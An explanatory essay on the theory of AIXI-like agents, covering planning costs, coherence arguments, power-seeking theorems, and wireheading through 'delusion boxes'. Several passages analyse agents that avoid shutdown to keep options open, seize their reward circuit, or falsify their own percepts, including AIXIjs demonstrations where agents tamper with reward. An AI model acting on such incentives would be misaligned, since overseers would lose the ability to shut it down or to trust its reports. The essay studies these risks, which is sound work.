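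Algorithms that solve linear programs in polynomial time have existed for decades, but the number of arithmetic operations they needed could grow with the number of digits in the data, as Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. In November 2026 OpenAI released an algorithm without this dependence, and it applies to planning in a known Markov decision process at any discount factor. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) describes it along with other AI results. The number of operations still depends on the number of states, and a world described by 30 yes-or-no facts has more than a billion states.

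If the agent cannot see the state, as with the cleaning robot and its covered sensor, the planner can no longer merge histories as easily. It has to track how likely each state is, which depends on everything the agent has done and observed. Leike and Hutter cite a proof that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether any policy has an expected value above a given threshold in such an environment over a finite horizon. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. A search through the 64¹⁰ futures needs little memory, because it can follow one future at a time and store only ten steps, but it takes decades. A fast method for the planning problem would give a fast method for every problem in the class. The result holds even if the agent's actions only gather information about the hidden state and cannot change it.

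When states are hidden and the horizon is infinite, finding an exactly optimal policy is undecidable. An agent that discounts future rewards can still find a nearly optimal policy by ignoring the distant future, but this requires a search like the one above. AIXI's class of environments is even more general, so none of these special cases makes it easier to compute.

### Bounded and sampled approximations

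In his 2003 paper, Hutter also defined AIXItl, a computable relative of AIXI. It considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t computing steps to choose an action. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of its expected reward. Before AIXItl acts, it searches all proofs up to a certain length and keeps only the programs it can prove never overestimate their expected reward. Each time it acts, it runs the remaining programs and takes the action of the one with the highest estimate.

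AIXItl avoids both the sum over environments and the tree of futures by searching through policies directly. No other policy within its limits on length and computing time can provably claim a higher expected reward. Unlike AIXI, it is computable, but it is still intractable, because each action takes on the order of t · 2^l steps, where l is the maximum policy length in bits and t is the maximum number of steps a policy may take per action. If l is 100 and t is 1,000, each action takes about 1.3 × 10³³ steps, or 40 million years on a machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second. Even then, 100 bits can store only about 12 characters of text.

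Another option is to give less weight to slow programs as well as to long ones, as Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2002 with his "speed prior". This makes the predictions computable, but Genewein and colleagues describe the resulting versions of AIXI as still impractical.

Joel Veness and colleagues made the best-known attempt at a practical version of AIXI in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2011). They replaced the class of all programs with a class of context trees, which predict the next bit from a limited number of the bits just before it. Simpler trees start with more weight. There are far too many trees to average one by one, but a data compression method called context-tree weighting calculates their exact weighted average. The work it does per bit grows only in proportion to the depth of the trees.

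To plan, the program simulates a limited number of futures at each step. It devotes more of them to actions that have done well so far and some to actions it has rarely tried. It then takes the action with the best average result. A thousand simulations of ten steps each require 10,000 predictions, while a full search would have to compare 10¹⁸ futures.

The same program learned, without being given the rules, to play several small games, including mazes, tic-tac-toe, rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent and a simplified form of poker. It also learned a version of Pac-Man where it could see only part of the board. It came close to optimal play in most of the small games, but not in Pac-Man.

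The reduction in computation makes the agent less general. A short program can describe an environment that gives a reward at every prime-numbered step, so AIXI would learn the pattern quickly. A context tree cannot represent this pattern, because it predicts from a fixed number of recent bits and the gaps between primes eventually become longer than that. In 2026 Genewein and colleagues described the work of Veness and others as more sophisticated than brute force, but concluded that practical algorithms that scale up remain "elusive".

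### Agents that predict themselves

Reflective AIXI, the version from the previous section that makes the agent part of its world, is also easier to approximate than the original. It relies on a reflective oracle, which answers at random in borderline cases. Without this randomness, a program could query the oracle about its own output and then print the opposite, making the oracle wrong. If the oracle instead returns "0" half the time and "1" half the time, the program also prints each symbol half the time, which is consistent with the oracle's answers.

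A reflective oracle can be limit computable. Wyeth and Hutter explain that reflective AIXI therefore has an anytime algorithm, which uses random numbers and can be stopped at any point for a provisional answer. The original AIXI has such an algorithm only if the agent accepts policies within ε of optimal. Neither version has a limit on how long it may take to reach a good answer.

Self-AIXI reduces the planning instead. It is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment, and learns to predict its own actions. It looks only one step ahead and chooses the action with the highest expected reward, assuming that it will then behave as it predicts.

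AIXI has to find the best action at every future step, which requires evaluating every action available at each one. Self-AIXI searches for the best action only at the current step and otherwise needs only averages, which it could estimate by sampling. If the total reward lies between 0 and 1, 10,000 simulated futures are enough to estimate an action's value with a standard error of at most 0.005, however many steps they cover. For 4 actions and 10 steps, that is 400,000 predicted percepts. However, the quality of Self-AIXI's choice depends on its predictions about itself, and its guarantees assume that an optimal policy is among the ones it considers possible. Wyeth and Hutter note that reflective oracles provide a way to satisfy this assumption. Self-AIXI's predictions may still require a sum over all programs.

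*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends this approach to several agents that predict one another. Each agent considers a range of possible universes, each a program that produces the agent's actions as well as its percepts. As with joint AIXI, the agent's choices become evidence about everything else. In one example, two identical agents can each cooperate or defect. Each would gain by defecting if the other's choice were fixed, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each agent expects its copy to make the same choice, so it cooperates.

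The agents' predictions are guaranteed to become accurate if the true universe is among those they consider. Ordinary AIXI cannot meet this condition when it interacts with another AIXI, because it considers only computable environments and the other agent is not computable. The new framework again uses reflective oracles to solve this problem. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* had already used them to construct a limit-computable class of environments that contains the agents themselves. It proved that agents using Thompson sampling in this class eventually reach a point where none of them could gain more than ε by changing only its own policy.

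In practice, neural networks now do most of the predicting. Genewein and colleagues explain that a large network trained to predict many different sequences learns to approximate the predictions of a Bayesian mixture. Training takes a lot of computation, but each prediction afterwards takes little, because the network does not have to evaluate every hypothesis again. In principle, this method could approach Solomonoff's predictor as the network and its training data grow. On this view, training a language model on text from the internet is a limited approximation of the sum over programs.

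AIXI would then need a planner on top of the predictor. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how far this role is filled by the search procedures built around current models, or by the habits the models acquire through reinforcement learning. They also acknowledge that AIXI theory has not been the main driver of modern AI. Kim and Lee's agent AIQI relies more on prediction and has no planner.

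### Costs for utility agents and for learners

If an agent with a utility function over world states starts out as ignorant as AIXI, it still has to do both of AIXI's calculations, learning which program describes its environment and comparing the futures its actions could lead to. The linear program for a known environment also stays the same, except that the utility u(s) replaces the reward r(s, a).

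No program can find the optimal action for every utility function. The state of the world can include a running total of the rewards an agent has received, and a utility function can equal that total. Such a program would therefore also find AIXI's optimal action, which is incomputable. Some utility functions are still easy to maximise, such as one that gives every state the same utility, since any action is then optimal.

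Removing the reward from the percepts makes the tree of futures smaller. If one of the four yes-or-no sensors in the planning example reported the reward, an agent without it would have 8 possible percepts instead of 16. Ten steps would give 32¹⁰ (about 1.1 × 10¹⁵) futures, roughly a thousandth of the earlier number. But a reward maximiser can read its score directly from each predicted percept, while the utility agent has to work out how likely each state of the world is at the end of each future and average the utility over those states. For some utility functions, this average is itself uncomputable.

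A learner that doesn't plan can avoid both calculations. Q-learning, a standard algorithm of this type, keeps an estimate q(s, a) of the total discounted reward that follows from taking action a in state s. After each step, it adjusts the estimate using the reward r that it received and the state s′ that it reached:

q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max q(s′, a′) − q(s, a)].

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state, and α sets the size of the adjustment. With 1,000 states and four actions, the algorithm stores 4,000 numbers. At each step it compares four of them and changes one. It doesn't simulate futures or use hypotheses about how the environment works.

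*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out that methods with a world model tend to need less data but more computation, which is why most of the algorithms in practical use do without one. Q-learning, which has no world model, has to visit each state many times. This is impossible if the states are, for example, all the images that a video game can show. The thesis describes how the deep Q-network (DQN) replaced Q-learning's table of estimates with a neural network that generalises from one image to similar ones. DQN learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen, and reached 75 per cent of a human tester's performance on 29 of 49 games. In 2016 the thesis reported that no proof of convergence was known for this kind of network.

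Without a planner, the learner also finds out about dangers by running into them. A Q-learner with a table has no estimate of how bad a pit is until it has fallen in, whereas a planner with a good world model can avoid a pit it has never fallen into.

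## What an observer can predict from an agent's objective

An observer who knows that a good planner wants to avoid pits can predict that it will avoid them. The observer doesn't need to repeat the planner's search, even if that search would take years. The more narrowly the observer can describe the objective, the more they can predict. If they know that an agent wants to win at chess, they can rule out most ways a game could end, but knowing only that it maximises some utility function may not let them rule out anything.

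### Predicting a win without predicting the moves

In the 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines watching the chess champion Garry Kasparov play a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. In any position he would guess the same next move for both, the best one he could find himself. But he expects Kasparov to win, and a draw or a loss would count against that belief.

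An observer can be much better at predicting the outcome of an agent's actions than the actions themselves. Suppose Kasparov makes 40 moves against a beginner, each chosen from 20 legal moves that the observer considers equally likely. The observer could be 99 per cent sure that Kasparov will win, but would have only a 1 in 20⁴⁰ (about 1 in 10⁵²) chance of guessing all his moves.

Yudkowsky also describes a friend driving him to the airport through a city that Yudkowsky doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, but if he knows that the friend wants to get him there, plans well enough and knows the city, he can predict that they will arrive, without knowing the roads or even where they started. In chess, the opponent's strength matters too, since an observer who knows Kasparov's goal and skill can predict little about a game against an equal. If Kasparov has secretly agreed to let a pupil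 win, his skill makes his defeat as predictable as his victory would normally be.

Some readers of the essay objected that none of this is special to intelligence, since a pinball always ends up in the hole at the bottom although nobody can predict its bounces. Another reader replied that someone who knew the odds of each bounce could work out where the ball would go without thinking about goals. If a barrier blocked the hole, the ball would stop there, but the driver would find a way round a closed road. A thermostat is a better comparison, because an observer can predict a room's temperature from the setting but can't say when the heating will come on without knowing the weather. Predicting a result from an objective therefore requires a system that adjusts its actions to reach the same result in different circumstances, and that system can be very simple.

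As an agent becomes more capable, an observer becomes less sure of its actions and more sure of their results. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, names this situation after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Anyone who could predict every move of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue could play equally well by making those moves.

The entry contrasts Deep Blue with RandomBlue, an imaginary program that picks each move at random, using the probabilities an observer assigns to Deep Blue's possible moves in that position. The observer's forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but the forecast of the game's result is very different. A surprising move by Deep Blue probably means that it has found an advantage the observer missed, while a surprising move by RandomBlue is probably a mistake.

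Arbital notes that moves can become predictable again when the domain is simple and closed enough that the observer already knows the best play. Tic-tac-toe is one example, and the cleaning robot with its four actions is another.

### A robot that only twitches

All these predictions start from a known goal. Some people have hoped to use coherence arguments to predict something about very capable agents without knowing their goals. According to these arguments, an agent will lose out unless it acts as if it were maximising expected utility. Suppose someone prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple, and will pay a penny each time to swap a fruit for one they prefer. Starting with a cherry, they pay for a banana, then an apple, then a cherry again, and end up with the same fruit and three fewer pennies. Proponents argue that a very capable agent would avoid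 such losses, so an observer can treat it as a utility maximiser.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that this conclusion excludes no behaviour at all, and gave the example of a robot that only twitches. Let π be the robot's policy, and define a utility function over complete histories of m steps:

u(a₁e₁…aₘeₘ) = 1 if every action in the history is the one that π prescribes at that point, and 0 otherwise.

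Following π guarantees a utility of 1, the maximum, so π is optimal. If the robot can twitch or stay still on each of two steps, the history "twitch, twitch" gets 1 and the other three get 0. If "still, still" gets the 1 instead, a robot that never moves is optimal. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, accepts this part of the argument and extends it to every object in the universe. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also concludes that coherence is consistent with any behaviour.

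A utility function over histories can also account for the fruit buyer's trades. If it ranks "trade in a circle and lose three pennies" above every other history, the buyer gets exactly what they want.

*There are no coherence theorems* raises a different objection, that coherence arguments don't establish their own conclusion. It argues that none of the theorems people usually cite, including John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem about expected utility, states that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless its behaviour can be represented as maximising expected utility. (A strategy is dominated if another one never does worse and sometimes does better.) Shah's objection would apply even if one of the theorems did state this.

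### Restricting the objective to outcomes

An observer can start to predict behaviour from the claim that an agent maximises utility once the utility depends only on certain features of the world. If the fruit buyer cares only about the fruit and money they have at the end, and prefers more money to less, no utility function makes the three trades optimal, because keeping the first cherry would have left them with the same fruit and three more pennies.

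*A simple toy coherence theorem* uses a setting of this kind. The agent moves through a world without randomness, and only the final state has value. Suppose a robot can reach the same junction at noon through the front door or the side door, and can then go to room A or room B. An observer sees it come through the front door and choose A. If the robot is optimal and values only its final location, A must be worth at least as much as B, so the observer can predict that it will also choose A after coming through the side door, unless the two rooms are worth exactly the same. If the robot has a utility function over whole histories, "A by the front door" and "A by the side door" are different outcomes, and the observer can't predict the second choice from the first.

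The restriction is easy to undo by accident. If the final state includes a complete log of the robot's movements, a function of that state can reward the robot for twitching. If every final state has the same value, every policy is optimal again. To predict what the agent will do, an observer needs to know that its objective ignores how it reaches the final state and prefers some final states to others.

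Several replies to Shah hold that capable agents will have objectives like this. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that coherence arguments give reason to think goal-directed behaviour is more likely, even if they can't prove that it will occur. One reason is that an agent that partly pursues outcomes does better by its own standards if it drops habits that interfere with that pursuit. However, this assumes that the agent already cares about outcomes to some degree, and the twitching robot does not.

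*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* argues that if it is useful to think of something as a utility maximiser, its behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to the person using that description. The utility function for the twitching robot is not useful in this way, because nobody can write it down without already knowing the robot's whole policy. An observer who knows the thermostat's setting, which is a single number, can predict the indoor temperature even in weather they have never seen.

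Developers want machines that achieve results, and they often train them by scoring those results. This is a good reason to expect capable agents to pursue outcomes. However, the expectation is based on facts about developers and training, so researchers have to check whether trained systems do pursue outcomes.

### Why most objectives favour keeping options open

An observer who knows that an agent cares about states of the world, but not which ones, can still predict something about its behaviour. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that in many environments, most reward functions over states make it optimal to keep options open, and in particular to avoid being shut down. A reward function here is any function that gives each state a number, so the result also applies to an agent that adds up a utility over world states.

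A robot in a hall, for example, can either switch itself off for good or enter a corridor and from there choose to stay permanently in the workshop or the kitchen. It maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, so any reward from passing through the hall or the corridor doesn't affect its choice. There are six ways to assign daily rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three possible endings.

| Off | Workshop | Kitchen | Best plan |
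|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Switch off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Switch off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on, go to the workshop |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on, go to the workshop |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on, go to the kitchen |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on, go to the kitchen |

Staying on is best in four of the six cases because going into the corridor keeps two of the three endings available, while switching off leaves only one. Each ending comes first in two cases, so no ending is better in itself.

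Turner and colleagues prove the general result by swapping rewards. If any reward function makes switching off the best plan, exchanging its rewards for "off" and "workshop" produces a function that makes staying on the best plan. The swap never turns two different functions into the same one, so at least as many functions favour staying on as favour switching off. "Most" here means that, among all the ways to assign any given set of rewards to the states, at least as many favour the option-keeping action as favour the alternative.

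The more options an agent has, the larger the majority of reward functions for which avoiding shutdown is optimal. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli examine a graph with one shutdown state and three others where the agent can stay forever. However a reward function's values are initially assigned to these states, avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least three quarters of the ways to reassign them. The same counting gives at least 99 per cent if there are 99 other states where the agent can stay. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps only one in a million reward functions over states would make it optimal for the player in the video game Pac-Man to die immediately.

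The 2019 paper also defines a state's power as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*(s) − R(s)].

V*(s) is the largest discounted total reward the agent can get from state s, and E averages over the reward functions it might have. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer influence, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If each reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, being off has a power of 1/2, the average of one such reward. The corridor has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such rewards. If the corridor led to nine rooms, its power would be 9/10.

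### What the theorem does not cover

The shutdown result applies to agents that maximise long-run average reward. In the fifth row of the table, the kitchen gives a reward of 3 a day and being off gives 2. If the corridor gives nothing and the robot discounts later rewards by a factor of γ per day, switching off is worth 2/(1 − γ) and going to the kitchen is worth 3γ/(1 − γ), so the robot stays on only if γ is above 2/3. Turner and colleagues also have a theorem that holds at every discount rate, but it requires a more symmetrical environment, such as one with two rooms where the first allows every pattern of movement that the second does and some extra ones.

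Counting reward functions is different from estimating how likely each one is. The paper acknowledges that some may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good one. If an observer is 70 per cent sure that the designers made this robot prefer being off, the best prediction is that it will switch itself off, regardless of what most reward functions in the table favour.

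*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an agent that values shutdown at 3, each of the main states in one room at 2 and each of those in another room at 1, so it shuts itself down. Most rearrangements of these values would produce an agent that stays on, but this agent acts on the values it has. To draw a conclusion about real agents, someone would have to show that small changes in design or training could easily have produced the rearranged values.

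Thorstad's other objection concerns how the modeller divides the world into states. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it might only count sheep. If the robot's "off" state became ten such states, one of them would have the highest reward in ten cases out of twelve, and most reward functions would favour Dreamland over the workshop and kitchen. If this prediction is sound, designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. But it may fail because an agent would care little about the differences between sheep-counting states, in which case the number of states was never a reliable guide to how agents treat shutdown either.

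The tendency can also disappear when the objective covers whole histories. Suppose that switching off only disconnects the robot's motors, and that the robot can still issue two different commands, which now do nothing. A utility function over histories can assign different values to these two futures, just as it can to the workshop and the kitchen. Two histories begin with switching off and two with entering the corridor, so each first step is best in half of the reassignments. As with the twitching robot, the utility function is not restricted to outcomes, so more control over the world gives no advantage on average.

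Even where the theorem applies, it does not show that agents will take control from people. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents that look far ahead tend to gather resources at others' expense. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) quotes Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who studies AI risk, as writing that agents with problematic objectives will generally have incentives to gain power "other things equal". But other things are often not equal. For example, Thorstad would find money useful for many of his goals but would not rob a bank, because he also values fairness and others' welfare. Similarly, suppose the robot can reach the kitchen only by locking out the person who holds its off switch, and its objective counts this as a loss of 2 a day. The kitchen is then worth 1 a day and being off is worth 2, so the robot switches off.

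The theorem also assumes an optimal policy, a finite number of states and an agent that can see which state it is in. Turner and Tadepalli relax these assumptions. They show that similar tendencies arise when decision-makers are "retargetable", which roughly means that changing some parameter can redirect them from one outcome to another. An agent can be retargetable even if it is far from optimal. However, these results still rely on counting parameter settings, so an observer again needs to know which settings are likely.

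### Full and partial knowledge of the objective

We can use the robot in the hall to compare a world-state utility agent with a reward maximiser. Suppose the designers want the robot in the kitchen, and a third door in the corridor leads to a cupboard containing the reward circuit. A robot in the cupboard can fix its reward signal at the maximum of 1 a day. The designers' scheme gives a reward of 0.9 a day in the kitchen and less elsewhere. The world-state agent's utility function ranks the kitchen first and gives no value to the cupboard or the signal.

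An observer who knows all this can predict that the world-state agent will go to the kitchen and that the reward maximiser, if it looks far enough ahead, will go to the cupboard.

Now suppose that the observer doesn't know which ending the designers prefer, and gives the kitchen a probability of 60 per cent, the workshop 30 per cent and being off 10 per cent. The observer can then be 90 per cent sure that the world-state agent will stay on, but only 60 per cent sure that it will end up in the kitchen. Arbital describes this as being more sure of an agent's instrumental strategies than of its goals. The prediction for the reward maximiser doesn't change, because the cupboard gives a reward of 1 and the designers' preferred ending gives only 0.9, whichever ending that is.

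The opposite happens if the observer knows what the designers want but not whether the robot can open the cupboard. The prediction for the world-state agent stays the same, but the reward maximiser could end up in either place. The observer can still expect the reward maximiser's signal to be at least 0.9.

| What the observer doesn't know | Reward maximiser | World-state utility agent |
|---|---|---|
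| Nothing relevant | Cupboard | Kitchen |
| Which ending the designers prefer | Cupboard | Stays on (90%), kitchen (60%) |
| Whether the robot can open the cupboard | High signal, in the kitchen or the cupboard | Kitchen |

An observer who knows only that an agent maximises reward knows something definite about its goal, but not how pursuing that goal will affect the rest of the world. If the agent instead maximises utility over world states, the type of design reveals almost nothing about its goal, but an observer who knows the utility function can ignore much of how the agent is built when predicting its behaviour.

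An observer also needs to count fewer cases to predict whether a reward maximiser will avoid shutdown. If a robot receives zero reward while off and rewards are never negative, staying on is at least as good as switching off, wherever the designers place the rewards. If the robot instead loses 0.3 reward a day for the energy it uses and can earn nothing in return, it does better by switching off.

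These predictions all assume that the agent has an accurate map of the building, just as Yudkowsky assumed that his driver knew the city. For AIXI, the observer would also need to know which universal prior it uses, since a bad one could keep AIXI in the hall permanently.

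## Four agents that can rewrite their own percepts

The robot in the hall could take control of its reward signal, but its other percepts were still accurate. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) considered four agents that can rewrite all of their percepts, each with a different objective. They argued that the agents seeking reward, a goal or correct predictions would all deceive themselves, and that only the agent seeking knowledge would keep paying attention to the world.

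### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau divide the environment into an inner environment, which is the world as we would normally think of it, and a delusion box that sits between this world and the agent's sensors. Each action has two parts:

aₜ = ⟨dₜ, a′ₜ⟩.

The inner environment responds to a′ₜ with a percept e′ₜ. The other part, dₜ, is a program that the agent has written for the box. The box runs it on the percept, and the agent receives the result:

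eₜ = dₜ(e′ₜ).

At first the program copies each percept unchanged. The cleaning robot could replace it with a program that turns every "dirt" into "no dirt", or one that ignores the inner environment and always shows a clean room.

All four agents plan in the same way as AIXI, but each has its own utility function u over histories. A horizon function w(t, k) sets how much the utility at a future step k counts when the agent plans at step t. The agent takes the action with the highest expected value of

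Σ w(t, k) · u(hₖ),

summed over future steps, where hₖ is the history up to step k.

| Agent | Utility u | Horizon w |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser | The latest reward, from 0 to 1 | 1 for each of the next m steps, then 0 |
| Goal seeker | 1 at the step when its percepts meet the goal, otherwise 0 | Halves with every step of delay |
| Prediction seeker | 1 if it predicted the latest percept correctly, otherwise 0 | 1 for each of the next m steps, then 0 |
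| Knowledge seeker | Minus the prior weight of all programs that still fit the history | 1 at the step m steps ahead, 0 at all others |

Ring and Orseau present their conclusions as "statements" supported by "arguments", and reserve the words "theorem" and "proof" for more rigorous work. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) also notes that their arguments look formal but are not complete proofs.

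### When a reward maximiser uses the box

The reward is part of the percept, so a reward maximiser can program the box to output a reward of 1 at every step. Whether it does so depends on P, the probability it assigns to the box existing, and r, the average reward per step it expects to earn without using the box.

If the box exists, using it earns 1 per step. If it doesn't exist, trying to use it earns at least 0. The value of using the box is therefore at least

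P · 1 + (1 − P) · 0 = P.

If the agent doesn't use the box, it earns r in a world that contains one and at most 1 in a world that doesn't. The value of not using the box is therefore at most

P · r + (1 − P) · 1 = 1 − P(1 − r).

The agent is certain to use the box once the lower limit on one value exceeds the upper limit on the other:

P > 1 − P(1 − r), which gives P > 1/(2 − r).

The threshold is 1/1.5 (about 0.67) for r = 0.5 and 1/1.1 (about 0.91) for r = 0.9. A designer can raise the threshold by increasing the reward for honest work, but it stays below 1 unless that reward is the maximum.

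The agent may start using the box well before this point, because the derivation makes the most pessimistic assumption about using the box and the most optimistic one about leaving it alone. Suppose that honest work pays 0.5 whether or not the box exists, and that trying to use a box that isn't there earns nothing. Using the box is then worth P, so the agent switches once P is above 0.5. If the agent can try the box and carry on working in the same step, trying it doesn't reduce what the agent earns from work, so any probability above zero is enough.

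Ring and Orseau also assume that the agent has explored enough to give the box as high a probability as the argument requires. AIXI might not explore enough. Under a dogmatic prior that predicts disaster if it ever changes the box's program, AIXI would never find out that the box works.

Using the box also carries no penalty. A penalty that the environment subtracted from the reward would make no difference, because the box would overwrite the result. Time spent reaching the box would matter. If the agent plans m steps ahead and must give up n steps of reward to reach the box, the box is worth m − n and honest work is worth m · r. With r at 0.9 and a horizon of 10 steps, losing even one step removes the box's advantage. With a horizon of 100 steps, the agent would give up as many as nine steps of reward to reach it.

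### A running agent

The *AIXIjs* demonstration includes such a journey. The program approximates AIXI by simulating possible futures, typically 600 per decision, each six steps long. The agent moves around a small maze looking for a dispenser that gives 100 points three times out of four, and it loses one point with each move. The maze also contains the tile that replaces every later reward with a number near 10¹⁶.

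At first the agent searched for the dispenser as its designer intended. Once the tile was within six steps, the agent stopped searching and went straight to it. After it arrived, every action brought the maximum reward, and the agent no longer did anything useful.

An observer who saw only the first part of the run could have concluded that the agent's only aim was to find the dispenser. Its behaviour changed when the tile came within its planning range, though its objective stayed the same. The agent knew the layout of the maze from the start, apart from the dispenser's position, so the demonstration doesn't show that an agent would discover such an opportunity for itself. The size of the reward also made the choice easy. Even a one-in-a-trillion chance that the tile worked would have been worth 10,000 points for a single step, against an average of 75 from the dispenser.

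Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, repeated the demonstration and added new kinds of tile. One changed the reward function, and two others altered the agent's observations so that every location seemed to contain a dispenser. Agents with little computing power sometimes missed the opportunity to tamper, but those that planned far enough ahead consistently took it. Majha and colleagues also point out that an agent has a reason to falsify its observations only if its reward depends on them.

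### Seeking goals and correct predictions

The goal seeker has no reward signal to take over, but it judges success entirely by its percepts. Suppose its goal is to see three checkpoints one after another, and walking past them takes eight steps. The box can show it the same images in three steps. Since utility halves with each step of delay, using the box is worth at least P · 2⁻³ and walking is worth at most 2⁻⁸. The agent will use the box if P is above 2⁻⁵, or about 3 per cent.

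This threshold is much lower than the reward maximiser's because the box saves time, and the goal seeker's horizon makes saved time very valuable. If walking also took three steps, the box would offer no advantage. Hibbard addresses the problem by calculating utility from a learned world model instead of directly from percepts.

The prediction seeker uses the box to make its percepts easy to predict, for example by programming it to output only zeros. Ring and Orseau argue that it will learn about the box before it learns to predict the inner environment. A predictor of this type makes roughly log₂(1/ρ) errors before it settles on a hypothesis with prior weight ρ, because each error rules out at least half of the remaining weight. If all the environments with a box have a combined weight of 1/8, the agent needs about three errors to conclude that there is a box. If the true environment has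 a weight of 2⁻⁵⁰, the agent would need about 50 errors to identify it, so it can start using the box and stop learning about the world long before then.

Both agents have to replace their observations, so they cannot observe the world while they use the box. The reward maximiser only needs to change one number in each percept and can leave the rest unchanged.

### Seeking knowledge

The knowledge seeker gains utility by ruling out programs that might describe its environment. Suppose eight equally likely programs remain, and each predicts a different sequence for the next three bits. If the agent lets the real bits through, only one program will still fit, and the agent's utility will rise from −1 to −1/8. If it programs the box to output 000, all eight programs will still fit, because each predicts that the box will do as instructed, and the agent's utility will stay at −1.

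In Muehlhauser's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau says that an agent cannot give itself new knowledge by manipulating its environment, because it already knows what it would put there.

Ring and Orseau claim only that this agent will not use the box "consistently". It might use the box once to check that it exists, or it could run a program that swaps every 0 and 1, which would lose no information. Their argument covers an ideal version of the agent that knows the true environment when it plans, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

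The argument also fails if the box can produce random output. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) lists several conditions for the agent to prefer the real environment, one of which is that a program can't generate random observations. This agent can't distinguish noise from information. Looking into a closed cupboard that has a 50 per cent chance of containing a mop halves the total weight of the programs that fit the history. Watching ten random black or white frames on a detuned television reduces that weight to 1/1024 of its earlier value, so the agent prefers the television. Orseau conceded in the interview that the 2011 agent works only in deterministic environments, that it might watch such a screen forever, and that this could count as self-delusion.

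Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, corrected this by changing the utility function. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, explain the difference using the agent's probability for a percept,

ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e),

where w(ν) is the agent's belief in environment ν and ν(e) is the probability that ν gives to the percept. A percept can be improbable because the agent is unsure which environment it is in, or because the environment itself is noisy. The 2011 agent values both kinds of surprise. The new agent values only the reduction in uncertainty about ν, measured as the entropy of its beliefs before the percept minus their entropy afterwards. The cupboard is worth one bit the first time it looks and nothing after that. If the agent already knows that the television shows random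 frames, watching is worth nothing at all.

*AIXIjs* tested this by placing a source of random percepts next to the agent's starting position. Two agents that seek improbable percepts, one with a utility function like the 2011 agent's, stayed to watch the noise, while the information seeker explored. In a maze without the noise source, where the agents also had to learn the layout, the information seeker visited 99 per cent of the reachable tiles in 200 steps, compared with 87 and 73 per cent for the other two.

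When only the dispenser's position was unknown, the two noise-seeking agents found it and stayed there, because its irregular rewards were the only remaining source of noise. They collected more reward than the approximation of AIXI, for which the thesis has no explanation. An observer would probably have concluded that they were seeking reward. The information seeker had nothing left to learn once it had found the dispenser, so it wandered at random.

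The information seeker needs a lot of computation because, for each simulated step, it has to work out how its belief in every hypothesis would change. In the worst case this multiplies the computation needed for planning by the number of hypotheses, which is 100 for a dispenser that could be on any tile of a 10 × 10 grid. In theory, however, the known computability bounds for knowledge seekers are no worse than those for AIXI with a finite lifetime. Leike and Hutter prove that nearly optimal versions of both kinds of knowledge seeker are limit computable, and that exactly optimal ones are at most one level above that.

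Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge seeker may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* presents it as an advantage that the agent needs no teacher to define its tasks by giving rewards. But this also leaves its designers without an obvious way to give it a task. Once a knowledge-seeking cleaning robot understood how dust settles, it would have no reason to remove any, and it might spill something to observe the result. *Model-based Utility Functions* makes a related objection, that the agent's utility and horizon functions are too specialised to solve the problem for agents designed for other purposes.

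### When the environment can change the agent's code

A reward maximiser that has set the box to output 1 gets the same reward whatever it does in the inner environment, so an observer can predict its reward signal but not its behaviour. Ring and Orseau argue that this changes if the agent has something to lose.

In the second part of Ring and Orseau's paper, the inner environment stores the agent's code and can read and overwrite it. An external machine with unlimited speed runs whatever code is stored there. Ring and Orseau compare the reward maximiser with a survival agent, whose utility at each step is 1 if its original code is intact and 0 otherwise. They argue that the best possible reward maximiser behaves exactly like the best possible survival agent.

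Suppose a robot plans ten days ahead. It can do a job that gives a real reward of 0.9 a day but carries a 10 per cent risk each day that something will overwrite its code, after which it gets nothing. It can also hide, which is safe but gives no reward. Its code stays intact for all 10 days if it hides and for about 5.9 days on average if it works. Without a delusion box, working is worth about 5.3 and hiding is worth 0, so the robot works. With the box, it can set its observed reward to 1 on every day that its code is intact, so hiding is worth 10 and working about 5.9, whatever the job's real reward is.

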